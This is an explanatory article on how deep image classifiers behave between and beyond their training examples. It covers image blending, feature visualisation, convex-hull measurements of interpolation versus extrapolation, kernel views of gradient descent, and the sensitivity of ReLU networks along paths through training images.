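# How deep neural networks behave between their training examples, and what aligned feature visualisation shows

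## Background: points between training examples, and images made by optimisation

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training sets those parameters using examples, such as correctly labelled photographs for a network that classifies images. The examples are finite, but the trained network produces an output for every possible input, and nearly all of those inputs were not checked during training. Researchers have studied how networks behave between the examples by feeding them blends of images, or images that lie along loops, planes and specially constructed paths. A related method, feature visualisation, creates images that make a chosen part of the network respond strongly, sometimes in a series that passes gradually from one part to another.

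### What a classifier computes

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images (Batra, *CS 4803 / 7643*, lecture slides). Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

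A classifier turns such a point into one score per class, the logits z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the scores for cat, dog and frog are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so the loss is about 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a frog. Training lowers the average loss over the training set. It computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. This procedure checks the function only at a finite set of points, as *mixup* (2017) notes in proposing to train on blended examples instead.

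Most networks in this literature are convolutional. *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of the textbook Deep Learning with Python, examines a small one that distinguishes cats from dogs in images of 180 by 180 pixels. The first layer slides 32 small detectors over the image, each covering a window of 3 by 3 pixels. The window fits into 178 positions in each direction, so each detector produces a grid of 178 by 178 numbers, called a channel. One of the 32 detectors appears to respond to diagonal edges. Later layers take the channels of earlier ones as input, and the last convolutional layer has 512 channels, each a grid of 7 by 7. The network averages each of these grids to a single number and classifies the image from the resulting 512 numbers.

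A layer's activations are the numbers it produces, and an image's representation at that layer is the full list of activations for that image. *Geodesics of learned representations* (Hénaff and Simoncelli, 2015) uses x for the pixels and y = f(x) for the representation.

### Two meanings of "interpolation"

Machine learning uses the word "interpolation" for two things that are easy to confuse. In *Fit without fear*, Belkin (2021) uses it for fitting the training data exactly, noise included. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) uses it the same way and relates it to the old problem of finding a polynomial that passes through given points. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, an exact fit means zero average loss. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) explains that this happens only when the output matches the label on every training example.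 A softmax output can approach that state but not reach it. Belkin focuses on the fact that large networks that fit their data exactly often predict new data very well, although statisticians long treated such a fit as a fault.

The other meaning of interpolation concerns inputs, and it is the one that covers behaviour between training examples. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) roughly defines it as a system making successful new predictions for inputs within the envelope of its training data. Researchers disagree about where that envelope lies. One strict candidate is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. Whether new images ever fall inside it is a separate question.

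Exact fit settles very little about it. Take two training points on a line, with the value 0 at x = 0 and the value 1 at x = 1. Every function of the form

g(x) = x + A·sin(πx)

passes through both, whatever the number A. Halfway between them the function equals 0.5 + A, which can be anything at all. Large networks have the same freedom on a grander scale: Belkin describes whole families of predictors that fit the data exactly, only some of which do well on unseen data. A simple experiment in Deep Learning with Python makes the point with handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. If one shuffles the labels, so that they bear no relation to the pictures, a modest network still drives its training loss down, while its results on held-out digits do not improve. What a network does between its examples therefore depends on the data, the architecture and the course of training, and one has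 to measure it.

### Blending two images

The simplest way to obtain an input between two others is to average them pixel by pixel. For endpoint images x₁ and x₂, the blend is

x(α) = αx₁ + (1−α)x₂, with α between 0 and 1.

The blend is x₁ at α = 1 and x₂ at α = 0, and for values in between it lies on the straight line joining them. Here are two greyscale images, two pixels high and three wide, where 0 is black and 1 is white. One has a white bar on the left, and the other has a white bar on the right.

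```
x₁ =  1  0  0      x₂ =  0  0  1
      1  0  0            0  0  1

x(0.5) =  0.5  0  0.5      x(0.75) =  0.75  0  0.25
          0.5  0  0.5                 0.75  0  0.25
```

Averaging two images changes the brightness of each pixel but moves nothing, so every contour of both images stays where it was, at reduced contrast. If one image has a white bar on the left of a black background and the other has a white bar on the right, their average has two grey bars and a black middle, whereas a person asked to draw the halfway picture would probably put one bar in the middle. With photographs, the result resembles a film exposed twice. In *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, Zhao and Simoncelli (2026) describe the result of fading one texture into another as a "double exposure".

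A blend of two images lies geometrically between them, but it may not look like anything a camera or a hand would produce. Deep Learning with Python notes that the average of two MNIST digits is usually not a digit, and explains this with the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural data occupy a thin, curved, connected part of the space of all possible inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, and very few of them look like digits. Under this hypothesis, those few are connected, so one digit can be morphed into another through a chain of images that all look like digits. The straight line between the same two digits passes through images that do not. The hypothesis fits a good deal of evidence, but it does not predict how a classifier will score the images on that line, which are valid inputs like any others.

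### Making an image that excites a chosen channel

Feature visualisation produces a synthetic image to show what a given part of a network responds to. The standard account is *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which uses GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on the large ImageNet photograph collection. The procedure resembles training, except that it adjusts the image and keeps the network's parameters fixed, rather than the other way round.

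One first picks an objective a(x), a number that measures how strongly the chosen part responds to image x. It can be the activation of a single unit at one position, the activations of a whole channel taken together, or the logit of a class. The image starts as random noise. The network processes it, and the chain rule of calculus then yields, for every pixel, the rate at which a(x) would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. One changes all the pixels a little in that direction and begins again. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the step as

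x_{t+1} = x_t + ε·∂a/∂x_t

where ε is the step size. The version in Deep Learning with Python starts from pixel values between 0.4 and 0.6 and takes 30 steps, dividing the gradient by its own length each time so that no step is wildly larger than another. For one channel of a network called Xception, a pattern of horizontal lines emerges, a little like water or fur.

The photographs in a collection that excite a channel most can leave unclear what it is responding to. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where either the bird or the branch could matter. Synthesising an image by optimisation builds up only what raises the activation, which Olah and colleagues argue separates the causes of the activation from things that merely accompany them.

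On its own, the procedure mostly fails, filling the image with fine, meaningless texture that the network still responds to strongly. Olah and colleagues relate this to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. They do not claim to explain the texture fully, but they trace part of the problem to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, because these layers create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

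The remedy is to constrain the image. One method subtracts a penalty R(x) from the objective, such as a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, though this also suppresses genuine edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before every step. A texture that works only when exactly aligned with the network's grid then loses its effect, while an eye still works after moving a few pixels. A third method restricts the search to images that a separate generative model can produce. These look the most realistic, but nobody can be sure which details came from the network under study and which from the generator.

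Olah and colleagues took 2,560 optimisation steps for most of their images. They shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also represented the image by its spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of raw pixel values, which does not change the objective but changes its direction of steepest ascent.

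Researchers differ on which objective to optimise. For pictures of a whole class, Olah and colleagues prefer the logit to the softmax probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to suppress the rival classes. Nguyen and colleagues see merit in the softmax because it takes those rivals into account. An image optimised for the "hartebeest" score alone may also excite the "impala" unit, perhaps even more strongly, and so fail to show what distinguishes hartebeest. The logit is therefore better suited to showing what counts as evidence for a class, and the softmax to showing what sets the class apart. Either objective produces a single extreme example, which may be incomplete because a unit can respond to several unrelated things. When the optimiser had to produce varied images for one GoogLeNet unit, they showed cats, foxes and cars. Later experiments have raised more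 serious doubts about how far such pictures can be trusted.

### Why two runs come out differently

Two runs of the procedure with the same objective produce different images. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) reports that eyes, edges and other landmarks appear in different places. This happens because each run starts from different noise and the objective has many local maxima, which are images that no small change can improve. Each maximum has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the optimiser reaches it. This variation is unsurprising for a channel, because the same detector operates at every position, so an eye at the upper left can score as well as one at the lower right.

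The bar images give a simple example of the mechanism. Let L and R be the average brightness of the left and right columns. Unit A computes max(0, L − R) and unit B computes max(0, R − L). The objective is A + B, which equals the absolute difference between L and R, and every pixel is kept between 0 and 1. If the starting noise is brighter on the left, each step brightens the left column and darkens the right until L = 1 and R = 0. If it is brighter on the right, the result is L = 0 and R = 1. Both results score 1, and the middle column keeps its starting noise because neither unit depends on it.

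Nguyen and colleagues observe that runs from different random starts often converge to similar results. They mean that similar kinds of thing appear in the pictures, though their positions can differ. For example, two runs can both produce dog faces but put them in different places.

### Three ways to be in between

Interpolation can mean moving between two inputs, between two representations, or between two visualisation objectives. These are different experiments, and the toy units A and B are enough to distinguish them.

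To move between inputs, we feed the network each blend x(α) and record its response. Units A and B output (1, 0) for the left bar and (0, 1) for the right bar. For the halfway blend, L and R are equal, so both units output 0. The images are fixed before the network processes them, and nothing is optimised.

Moving between representations means taking a weighted average of the responses, αf(x₁) + (1−α)f(x₂), and then looking for an image that produces that average. In a purely linear network, blending the two images in the same proportions would produce this response. In this example, the halfway point is (0.5, 0.5), which no image can produce because A and B can never both be positive. The nearest attainable responses are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and many different images produce each one. Hénaff and Simoncelli encounter both problems in real networks and need an extra rule to choose among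 the candidate images.

An image made between two others depends heavily on the representation used to make it. Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2012), in *Better Mixing via Deep Representations*, averaged a face with its 200th nearest neighbour in a face database. One of the averages made in pixels had two overlapping mouths, but averaging in the second layer of a network that can turn its representations back into images gave one mouth. For a face and its nearest neighbour, the choice between pixels and layers made no visible difference. Zhao and Simoncelli found that a representation from an object-recognition network gave patchworks of the two endpoint textures, while 512 statistics they had trained for textures gave uniform intermediate textures. An in-between image is therefore evidence about the representation that produced it, and a different layer or network may give a different image.

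Moving between two objectives requires no endpoint images. For each weight w from 0 to 1, one makes a new picture by maximising (1−w)·a₁(x) + w·a₂(x), where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of two channels. With A and B at equal weight, the optimiser produces one full white bar, on the left or the right depending on the noise, whereas the halfway blend had two grey bars. Olah and colleagues made such series between pairs of GoogLeNet channels and compared them to moving through the internal code of a generative model. The comparison is loose, because a generative model decodes each code directly, while each frame here comes from its own search. Differences in layout between those searches can easily hide the difference between the channels, unless one couples the frames so that their landmarks line up. Even a perfectly smooth series would not show how the network's class scores change along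 a pixel blend of two photographs.

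## Whether new images lie between training images

The convex hull of a training set is the set of all points that can be made by averaging its examples, using non-negative weights that sum to 1. For three points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the triangle they form. For a training set, it has thousands of corners in thousands of dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) says that a network interpolates when a new input lies inside this hull or on its boundary, and extrapolates otherwise. This definition depends only on where the input lies, not on whether the network's answer is right.

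"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" disputes the common belief that networks do well because new inputs fall inside the convex hull of the training data. It argues that this practically never happens in more than about 100 dimensions.

### How many examples it would take

The theoretical part of the argument concerns points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues quote a theorem of Bárány and Füredi from 1988, which puts the threshold at

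N ≈ 2^(d/2) / d

As they state it, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to 0 below this threshold and to 1 above it. At d = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or roughly 10¹³ examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions. The theorem describes what happens as d grows without limit, so the figure for d = 100 is only a rough guide.

The part of the statement about probability 1 is too optimistic. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) calculates the expected fraction of the ball that the hull fills, which equals the probability that a new point drawn uniformly from the ball lands in the hull. That fraction tends to e^(−x) when N grows like (d/2x)^(d/2). For a probability of one half, x is 0.69, and the formula gives about 10⁹³ examples at d = 100. With 10¹³ examples,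 the probability would still be close to zero. The formula also suggests that the probability becomes small even in fairly low dimensions. For 50,000 examples it gives about 0.56 in 10 dimensions, 0.03 in 20 and 0.0007 in 30, though it is less reliable at such small d.

### Why a low intrinsic dimension does not help

Photographs are not random points in a ball. If the manifold hypothesis is right, a few numbers might be enough to specify a natural image, and one might hope to replace d in the formula with the count of those numbers, called the intrinsic dimension.

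A circle shows why this fails. One number, the angle, specifies each point on it. The hull of a thousand training points on the circle is a polygon with a thousand corners, and the circle bulges out beyond every side. A new point on the circle lies between two training points along the circle but outside the polygon, however many training points are added. This happens because weighted averages of two points lie on the straight line between them, which leaves the curve.

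The relevant dimension is therefore that of the smallest flat subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains all the data. For the circle it is two. Balestriero and colleagues checked this in simulations with 500,000 random trials. One of their datasets was a one-dimensional curve that followed a continuous path around a simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. They report that the number of samples needed to keep a constant chance of a new point landing inside the hull rose exponentially with the number of dimensions the path passed through. When they instead drew points from a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions to the space around it made no difference.

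The exponential rate does not hold for all curves. On a path made of straight segments, a new point is inside the hull once its segment has a sample on each side of it, but a new point on a circle is outside the hull no matter how many samples there are.

### The share of test images inside the hull

Balestriero and colleagues first tested real images using their pixels. They cut out central patches of increasing size, or shrank whole images to a few pixels, and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images treated the same way. The share fell roughly exponentially as size increased and was negligible well below the full image size. Their largest patches had 147 dimensions, which is 19 per cent of an MNIST image, 5 per cent of a CIFAR image and less than 1 per cent of an ImageNet image.

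A network can separate the classes in a space other than pixel space, so they repeated the count in three representations of 512 numbers each. Two came from ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, one with its random starting parameters and one after training on ImageNet. The third, for comparison, was a random projection, in which each number is a randomly weighted sum of the pixels. For each representation, they used 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 numbers, picked at random.

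| Test images inside the hull | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random projection | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST, untrained ResNet-18 | 94% | 21% | 0% |
| MNIST, pretrained ResNet-18 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR, random projection | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR, untrained ResNet-18 | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| CIFAR, pretrained ResNet-18 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet, random projection | 81% | 48% | 22% |
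| ImageNet, untrained ResNet-18 | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| ImageNet, pretrained ResNet-18 | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Dropping coordinates cannot lower these shares, because an image that is a weighted average of training images in all 512 coordinates is the same weighted average in any 30 of them. The 1 per cent for ImageNet with pretrained weights is therefore an upper limit for the full representation, apart from sampling error.

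I think the comparison between trained and untrained networks is the most informative part of the table. An untrained ResNet-18 is useless for recognising objects, but on CIFAR and ImageNet its shares are almost the same as the pretrained network's. On MNIST the pretrained shares (52 ± 17 and 14 ± 12) are higher, but they vary a great deal with the choice of coordinates. So training does not generally improve a representation by bringing new images inside the hull.

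### How far outside they lie

Membership of the hull is a yes-or-no matter, and an image just outside gets the same "no" as one very far away. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured the distance. For a test image x and training images x₁ to x_n, he searched for the weights a₁ to a_n, non-negative and summing to 1, that minimise

‖x − (a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n)‖²

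If the minimum is zero, x is in the hull. It was above zero for every test image of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, with colour values from 0 to 255, the farthest test image was about 3,500 from the hull. The hull's diameter, the distance between its two most distant corners, was 13,621. Yousefzadeh gives the ratio as "about 27%", although the published numbers work out at 25.7 per cent. This ratio describes the farthest test image, not a typical one. It also looks small partly because the diameter is so large, close to the 14,134 between an entirely black image and an entirely white one. The average distance between two training images was 4,838, and the farthest test image's distance from the hull was 72 per cent of that.

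Comparison with random data gives a better reason to call the test images close. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values of all the images, the test points lay much farther from the hull, and points drawn at random from the whole pixel range lay farther still. Real test images lie closer because each resembles some training images. For one of them, the nearest point of the hull was a blend of 26 training images. But moving an image to the hull visibly altered the object in it, so the gap is not just noise. He concludes that classifying these images requires extrapolation "to a moderate degree". Even in a trained ResNet's last layer before classification, which represents each image with 64 numbers, every CIFAR-10 test image lay outside the hull.

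This leads to his claim about decision boundaries, the surfaces where a classifier's answer changes from one class to another. Training shapes them inside the hull, but they also extend through the rest of the input space, and accuracy on test images depends partly on their shape outside the hull. Good behaviour inside it guarantees little about behaviour outside. For example, the functions x and x + 0.001x¹¹ differ by at most 0.001 between −1 and 1, but by about 177 at x = 3.

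Yousefzadeh illustrates the point with small networks on a two-dimensional problem, where thirty units were just enough to separate the two classes. Three networks of that size, trained in different ways, all separated the training points perfectly, but their boundaries differed slightly inside the hull and visibly outside it. In a later paper, *Over-parameterization*, Yousefzadeh (2022) argues that controlling how the boundaries extend outside the hull requires more parameters than the training data do, and that the training procedure then selects among the many possible extensions. His lemmas concern polynomials, and he applies the conclusion to networks using approximation theory. I find this account plausible for photographs, but the demonstrations are in two dimensions.

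### Close to the training data, in or out of the hull

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. The activations of a layer may form a curved, low-dimensional surface, and the paper argues that the hull should be taken in coordinates that follow this surface. For the circle, the coordinate is the angle. A new point's angle lies between two training angles, so the point is inside the hull in this coordinate even though it is outside the polygon.

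To find such coordinates, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. An autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow middle layer and reconstructs it, learned to reproduce those 128 activations. The rest of the classifier then received the reconstruction in place of the original. With eight numbers in the middle layer, or even four, accuracy was about the same as before, and in those few coordinates nearly all the test images lay inside the hull.

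I put little weight on that last figure. In four dimensions, tens of thousands of training points will surround nearly any new point, as the high shares at 10 dimensions in the table suggest. Balestriero and colleagues warn that reducing dimensions can make new points appear to lie between training points when they don't. They tested eight popular reduction methods on the corners of a hypercube. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, but the two-dimensional maps lost this information.

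The other half of Bonnasse-Gahot's study, which is more convincing, compared two predictors of a correct answer: whether an image was inside the hull, and how close it was to the nearest training example. The comparison was possible because about half of the test images were inside the hull when the middle layer had 16 numbers. Closeness accounted for most of the predictive power, while the contribution of hull membership was inconsistent across networks and datasets. Images outside the hull but near a training example were likely to be classified correctly, more so than images inside the hull but far from any example. The exception was a group of networks that performed poorly on CIFAR-10, for some measures of distance.

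### Similarity as the network measures it

If closeness to the training images matters, we need a way to measure it. Pixel distance works poorly, because moving a cat slightly to the left changes many pixels even though the image still shows the same cat. A line of theory that began with Pedro Domingos derives a measure from the training process.

A kernel machine, an older type of model, uses a function K to score the similarity of two inputs. Its prediction for x is a constant plus a weighted sum of the similarities K(x, x_n) between x and the training examples x_n. K is often a Gaussian curve that falls off with distance, and *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains that the closest examples then determine the prediction. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), Domingos proved that gradient descent gives any differentiable model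 approximately the form of a kernel machine.

Let f(x, θ) be the network's output for input x with parameters θ, and let ∇f(x, θ) be the list of rates at which that output changes with each parameter. At time t in training, the similarity of two inputs is the inner product

K_t(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ_t) · ∇f(x′, θ_t)

It is large when the same adjustment of the parameters pushes both outputs strongly in the same direction. A training step that corrects the error on example x_n moves the parameters along ∇f(x_n, θ_t), and this shifts the output for any other input x in proportion to K_t(x, x_n). Adding up these shifts over all N examples and the whole of training, from time 0 to time T, gives

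f(x, θ_T) = f(x, θ₀) − (1/N) Σ_n ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, x_n) · ℓ′_n(t) dt

where ℓ′_n(t) is the rate at which the loss on example n changes with the network's output for it. The path kernel is the integral of K_t over training. So the final prediction is the untrained network's output plus a correction from every training example, which is larger for examples that the network got badly wrong and for examples similar to x in this sense.

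The original theorem assumes infinitely small training steps. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) removes that assumption with an exact formula that has one kernel machine for each training step. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, March 2026) extends the result to the methods people use in practice, which compute each step from a small random batch of examples. With momentum, corrections from earlier steps persist and fade exponentially. RMSprop and Adam, which adapt the step size for each parameter, also change how the similarity weighs the parameters. These versions describe the output averaged over the random batches, up to an error that shrinks with the step size. They require smooth networks, but many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so are not smooth at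 zero.

The name "interpolation formulas" can mislead, because the prediction is not an average of training labels (the weights can be negative and need not sum to 1) and the input need not be near the data. For the one-parameter model f(x) = wx, the gradient is x and the similarity of two inputs is their product. A training example at 2 has similarity 4 to itself and 20 to an input at 10, so correcting the error at 2 moves the output at 10 five times as far as the output at 2. The formula holds for every input, including random noise, and for wrong predictions as well as right ones, so it does not by itself explain why a network predicts well. The particular similarity that training produces could explain this.

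Guo and colleagues studied gradient similarity in a two-dimensional problem. One class lay on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 and the other inside the smaller disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.8. They fixed several anchor points and found the 100 training points nearest to each. By ordinary distance, most of these neighbourhoods contained both classes. By gradient similarity, scaled so that an input has similarity 1 to itself, the neighbourhoods became progressively more uniform in label during training, until most neighbours of each anchor shared its label. In this small example, the network organised inputs by class even though any new point on the circle would lie outside the convex hull of the training set, as explained earlier, and so count as extrapolation under the hull definition.

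The same pattern appeared with 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Similarities within and between classes were mixed before training, but afterwards they were high within classes and near zero between them. These networks used ReLU units, which the theory does not strictly cover, so the results only illustrate it. Since the networks had learned to separate these classes, the experiment cannot establish whether the new similarity causes good predictions or merely accompanies them.

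The measure also gives some indication of where a network will fail. When a network was trained only on the digits 0 to 4, its gradients for those digits formed clear clusters, while its gradients for 5 to 9 stayed entangled. Guo and colleagues used a toy network to show one way a network can fail on new inputs. They trained six ReLU units to fit y = 2x + 1 on inputs from 0 to 1.98, with one unit set to activate only for inputs above 2. No training example activated that unit, so training never adjusted it, but it contributed to every prediction for inputs above 2, and the test error stayed higher than in a network without such a unit.

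### What follows from being outside the hull

The measurements show that new images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are not weighted averages of training images, so this cannot explain why classifiers work on them. The random-point theorems suggest that any feasible amount of extra data is unlikely to change this. The measurements do not show that new images are unlike the training data, or that networks can handle every kind of input. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* suggests that both sides of the dispute are probably right, because most predictions are close to interpolation along the data manifold but count as extrapolation under the hull definition.

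Predictions can also be accurate outside the hull. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves this for holomorphic functions, which are smooth enough to extend to complex numbers and arise in many problems with differential equations. The training inputs fill a cube, and the test inputs may all lie outside it, within a larger box whose size depends on how smooth the function is. For suitable polynomials and smooth networks, the error in the larger box still shrinks as a power of the number of training examples. The theorems exclude functions that are well behaved in the cube but erratic just outside it. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs form such a well-behaved function, so the result shows only that image classifiers might also predict accurately outside the hull.

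A blend of two training images always lies inside the hull, where no CIFAR-10 test photograph falls. High accuracy on test photographs is therefore not direct evidence of how a network handles blends. In principle, a network could classify every new photograph correctly and still behave erratically on the straight line between two training images.

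## How sharply the output changes on a loop through three training images

A classifier's output can change slowly or abruptly along a path between training images. ReLU networks are convenient for studying this because their scores are piecewise linear functions of the input.

### Straight pieces and corners

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant. If the total is positive, the unit is on and outputs that total; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. While no unit switches on or off, each logit is a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so the logits are an affine function of the image, Ax + b. The inputs that share this function form a linear region. At the edge of the region a unit switches, and the logits change slope without jumping.

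Every input can be given a code with one digit per unit, 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, prove that each code specifies a single linear region, which may be empty. Their method also covers networks such as ResNets, where skip connections carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it.

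A network with one input and two units is enough to see this. Suppose the training examples are three points on the parabola x²: the value 0 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2. The network

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1)

fits all three exactly.

| Input | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 00 | 0 |
| between 0 and 1 | 10 | x |
| above 1 | 11 | 3x − 2 |

No input has the code 01, because no number is both below 0 and above 1. Between the training points, the network follows the chords of the parabola. Its error is x(1 − x) on the first chord and (x − 1)(2 − x) on the second. Both are zero at the training points and reach 1/4 halfway between them.

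A chord is a mild way to be wrong. With one more unit, the network

g(x) = 11·ReLU(x) − 20·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 12·ReLU(x − 1)

fits the same three points, but its output at x = 0.5 is 5.5, where the parabola has the value 0.25.

### Networks trained on a parabola and a circle

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, a paper from September 2026, measured how trained networks behave in such cases. If straight lines join samples that are h apart, the error is at most

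h² · max|f″| / 8

where f″ is the second derivative of the target, a measure of how strongly it curves. For x² the second derivative is 2, which gives the h²/4 of the example above. Halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter but never to zero. Shifting each chord down by half its largest error halves the bound again, because the line is then slightly too low at the ends and slightly too high in the middle. This is the best that straight pieces of that width can do, although the line no longer passes through the samples.

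Both trained networks were less accurate than equal straight pieces would have been. One, with ten units, was trained on samples of x² between −1 and 4. Its output equalled x² only at isolated points and was wrong by up to 0.270 between them. Ten units allow eleven straight pieces, and eleven equal chords over that range would be wrong by only about 0.05. The second network, with twelve units, was trained to turn an angle into the matching point on a circle of radius 1. It produced a polygon with twelve corners, which did not have to lie on the circle, and its radius was wrong by up to 0.08. A regular polygon with twelve corners on the circle would be wrong by at most 0.034.

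Rocha and colleagues then trained 24 networks of eight widths on the parabola. Each network's largest error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times the minimum possible with the number of pieces it used, and in 23 of the 24 it also exceeded the error of chords through the samples. More data helped mainly by moving the corners to better places. When they raised the number of samples from 5 to 150 at a fixed width of twelve units, the number of corners in use rose only from 10 to 12, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052.

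We can measure these errors because the correct value of x² is known everywhere. Nobody can say what probability a classifier ought to give the digit 3 when its input is the average of an image of a 3 and an image of an 8, but we can still measure how abruptly its output changes.

### Slope and switching

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, used two measures. One is the Jacobian norm. The Jacobian is a table with an entry J_ij for each class i and pixel j, giving the rate at which the probability of the class changes as the pixel becomes brighter. The norm combines all the entries into one number:

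‖J‖ = √(Σ_ij J_ij²)

If we add random noise with a small variance ε to every pixel, the expected squared change in the probabilities is about ε‖J‖². The norm therefore measures the response to a typical small disturbance, rather than the worst-case disturbance used in an adversarial example.

The other measure counts transitions, the switches of individual units along a path. The study sampled about a million points on the path, recorded the code at each, and counted the digits that changed between consecutive points. In the small network f, moving from x = −1 to x = 2 changes the code from 00 to 10 and then to 11, for a total of two transitions.

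The count doesn't measure how much the slope changes at each corner. If the weights 11, −20 and 12 in g become 1.1, −0.2 and 2.1, the network still fits the three training points and has three corners at the same places, but its output at 0.5 drops from 5.5 to 0.55.

### Three loops

For the test between training images, Novak and colleagues trained a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from all the units of the previous layer. It had 20 layers of 200 ReLU units and classified every MNIST training image correctly. They trained it 128 times and averaged the measurements along three kinds of closed loop:

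- a random ellipse, which almost certainly passes nowhere near a real digit;
- an ellipse through three training images of different classes;
- an ellipse through three training images of the same class.

To construct an ellipse through three images, they mapped the images to the corners of an equilateral triangle, drew the circle through those corners and mapped the circle back into the space of images. In formulas, the point at angle θ is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, with weights

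w_i = 1/3 + (2/3)·cos(θ − θ_i)

where the three images sit at the angles θ₁ = 60°, θ₂ = 180° and θ₃ = 300°. At each of these angles one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Halfway between the first two images the weights are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, so the picture shows both digits overlaid, with a faint negative of the third. One weight is negative everywhere on the loop except at the three images themselves. The loop therefore runs outside the triangle of true blends and touches it only at the corners.

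The Jacobian norm stayed roughly level along the random ellipses. Along the loops through training images, it fell sharply near each of the three images and rose again between them, more so when the images were of different classes. The density of transitions followed the same pattern. Novak and colleagues conclude that the function is much more stable near the training data than away from it. They attribute the difference between same-class and different-class loops to mixtures of the same digit looking more like real digits, which they say need not hold for more complicated images.

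Part of that difference has a simpler explanation. On a loop through a 3, an 8 and a 5, the probability of "3" has to fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and climb back, so the output must change sharply somewhere. On a loop through three 3s, that probability can stay near 1 throughout.

The softmax also contributes to the dips at the training images. Novak and colleagues show that if the logits are about equally steep everywhere, the correct class's part of the Jacobian norm is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that class. This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A network that is confident about its training images would therefore have a norm about 25 times smaller there than where p = 0.5, even if its logits were no flatter. The transition count also falls near the training images, and it does not involve the softmax, so confidence alone cannot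 explain the whole pattern.

### Sensitivity and accuracy on new images

Novak and colleagues mainly studied whether less sensitive networks also do better on images they have not seen. They measured this with the generalisation gap, the accuracy on training images minus the accuracy on test images. They trained 335,671 networks with randomly chosen settings, up to 65 layers deep and up to 65,536 units wide. The main comparison on CIFAR-10 covers 2,160 networks that all classified every training image correctly, so any difference between them lies in how they treat other inputs.

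Networks with a lower average Jacobian norm at the test images tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, and smaller experiments on other image datasets gave the same result. The transition count did not work as a general predictor because it depends heavily on the number of units in a network. Large size did not itself hurt performance, and the network that did best on CIFAR-10 test images had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training set.

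The study also compared pairs of networks that shared every setting except one. Networks trained on random labels had a higher Jacobian norm than their partners trained on the true labels. This is expected because fitting random labels forces the network to separate images that look alike. Networks that computed each training step from all 50,000 images had a higher norm and a larger generalisation gap than networks that used small random batches. The full-batch networks also used a different optimisation method, L-BFGS, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of batch size from that of the optimiser. This comparison was also the only one in which the transition count did not follow the generalisation gap.

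The Jacobian norm is a less reliable guide for a single image. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. This can happen because the factor p(1 − p) is equally small whether the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 or 0.99.

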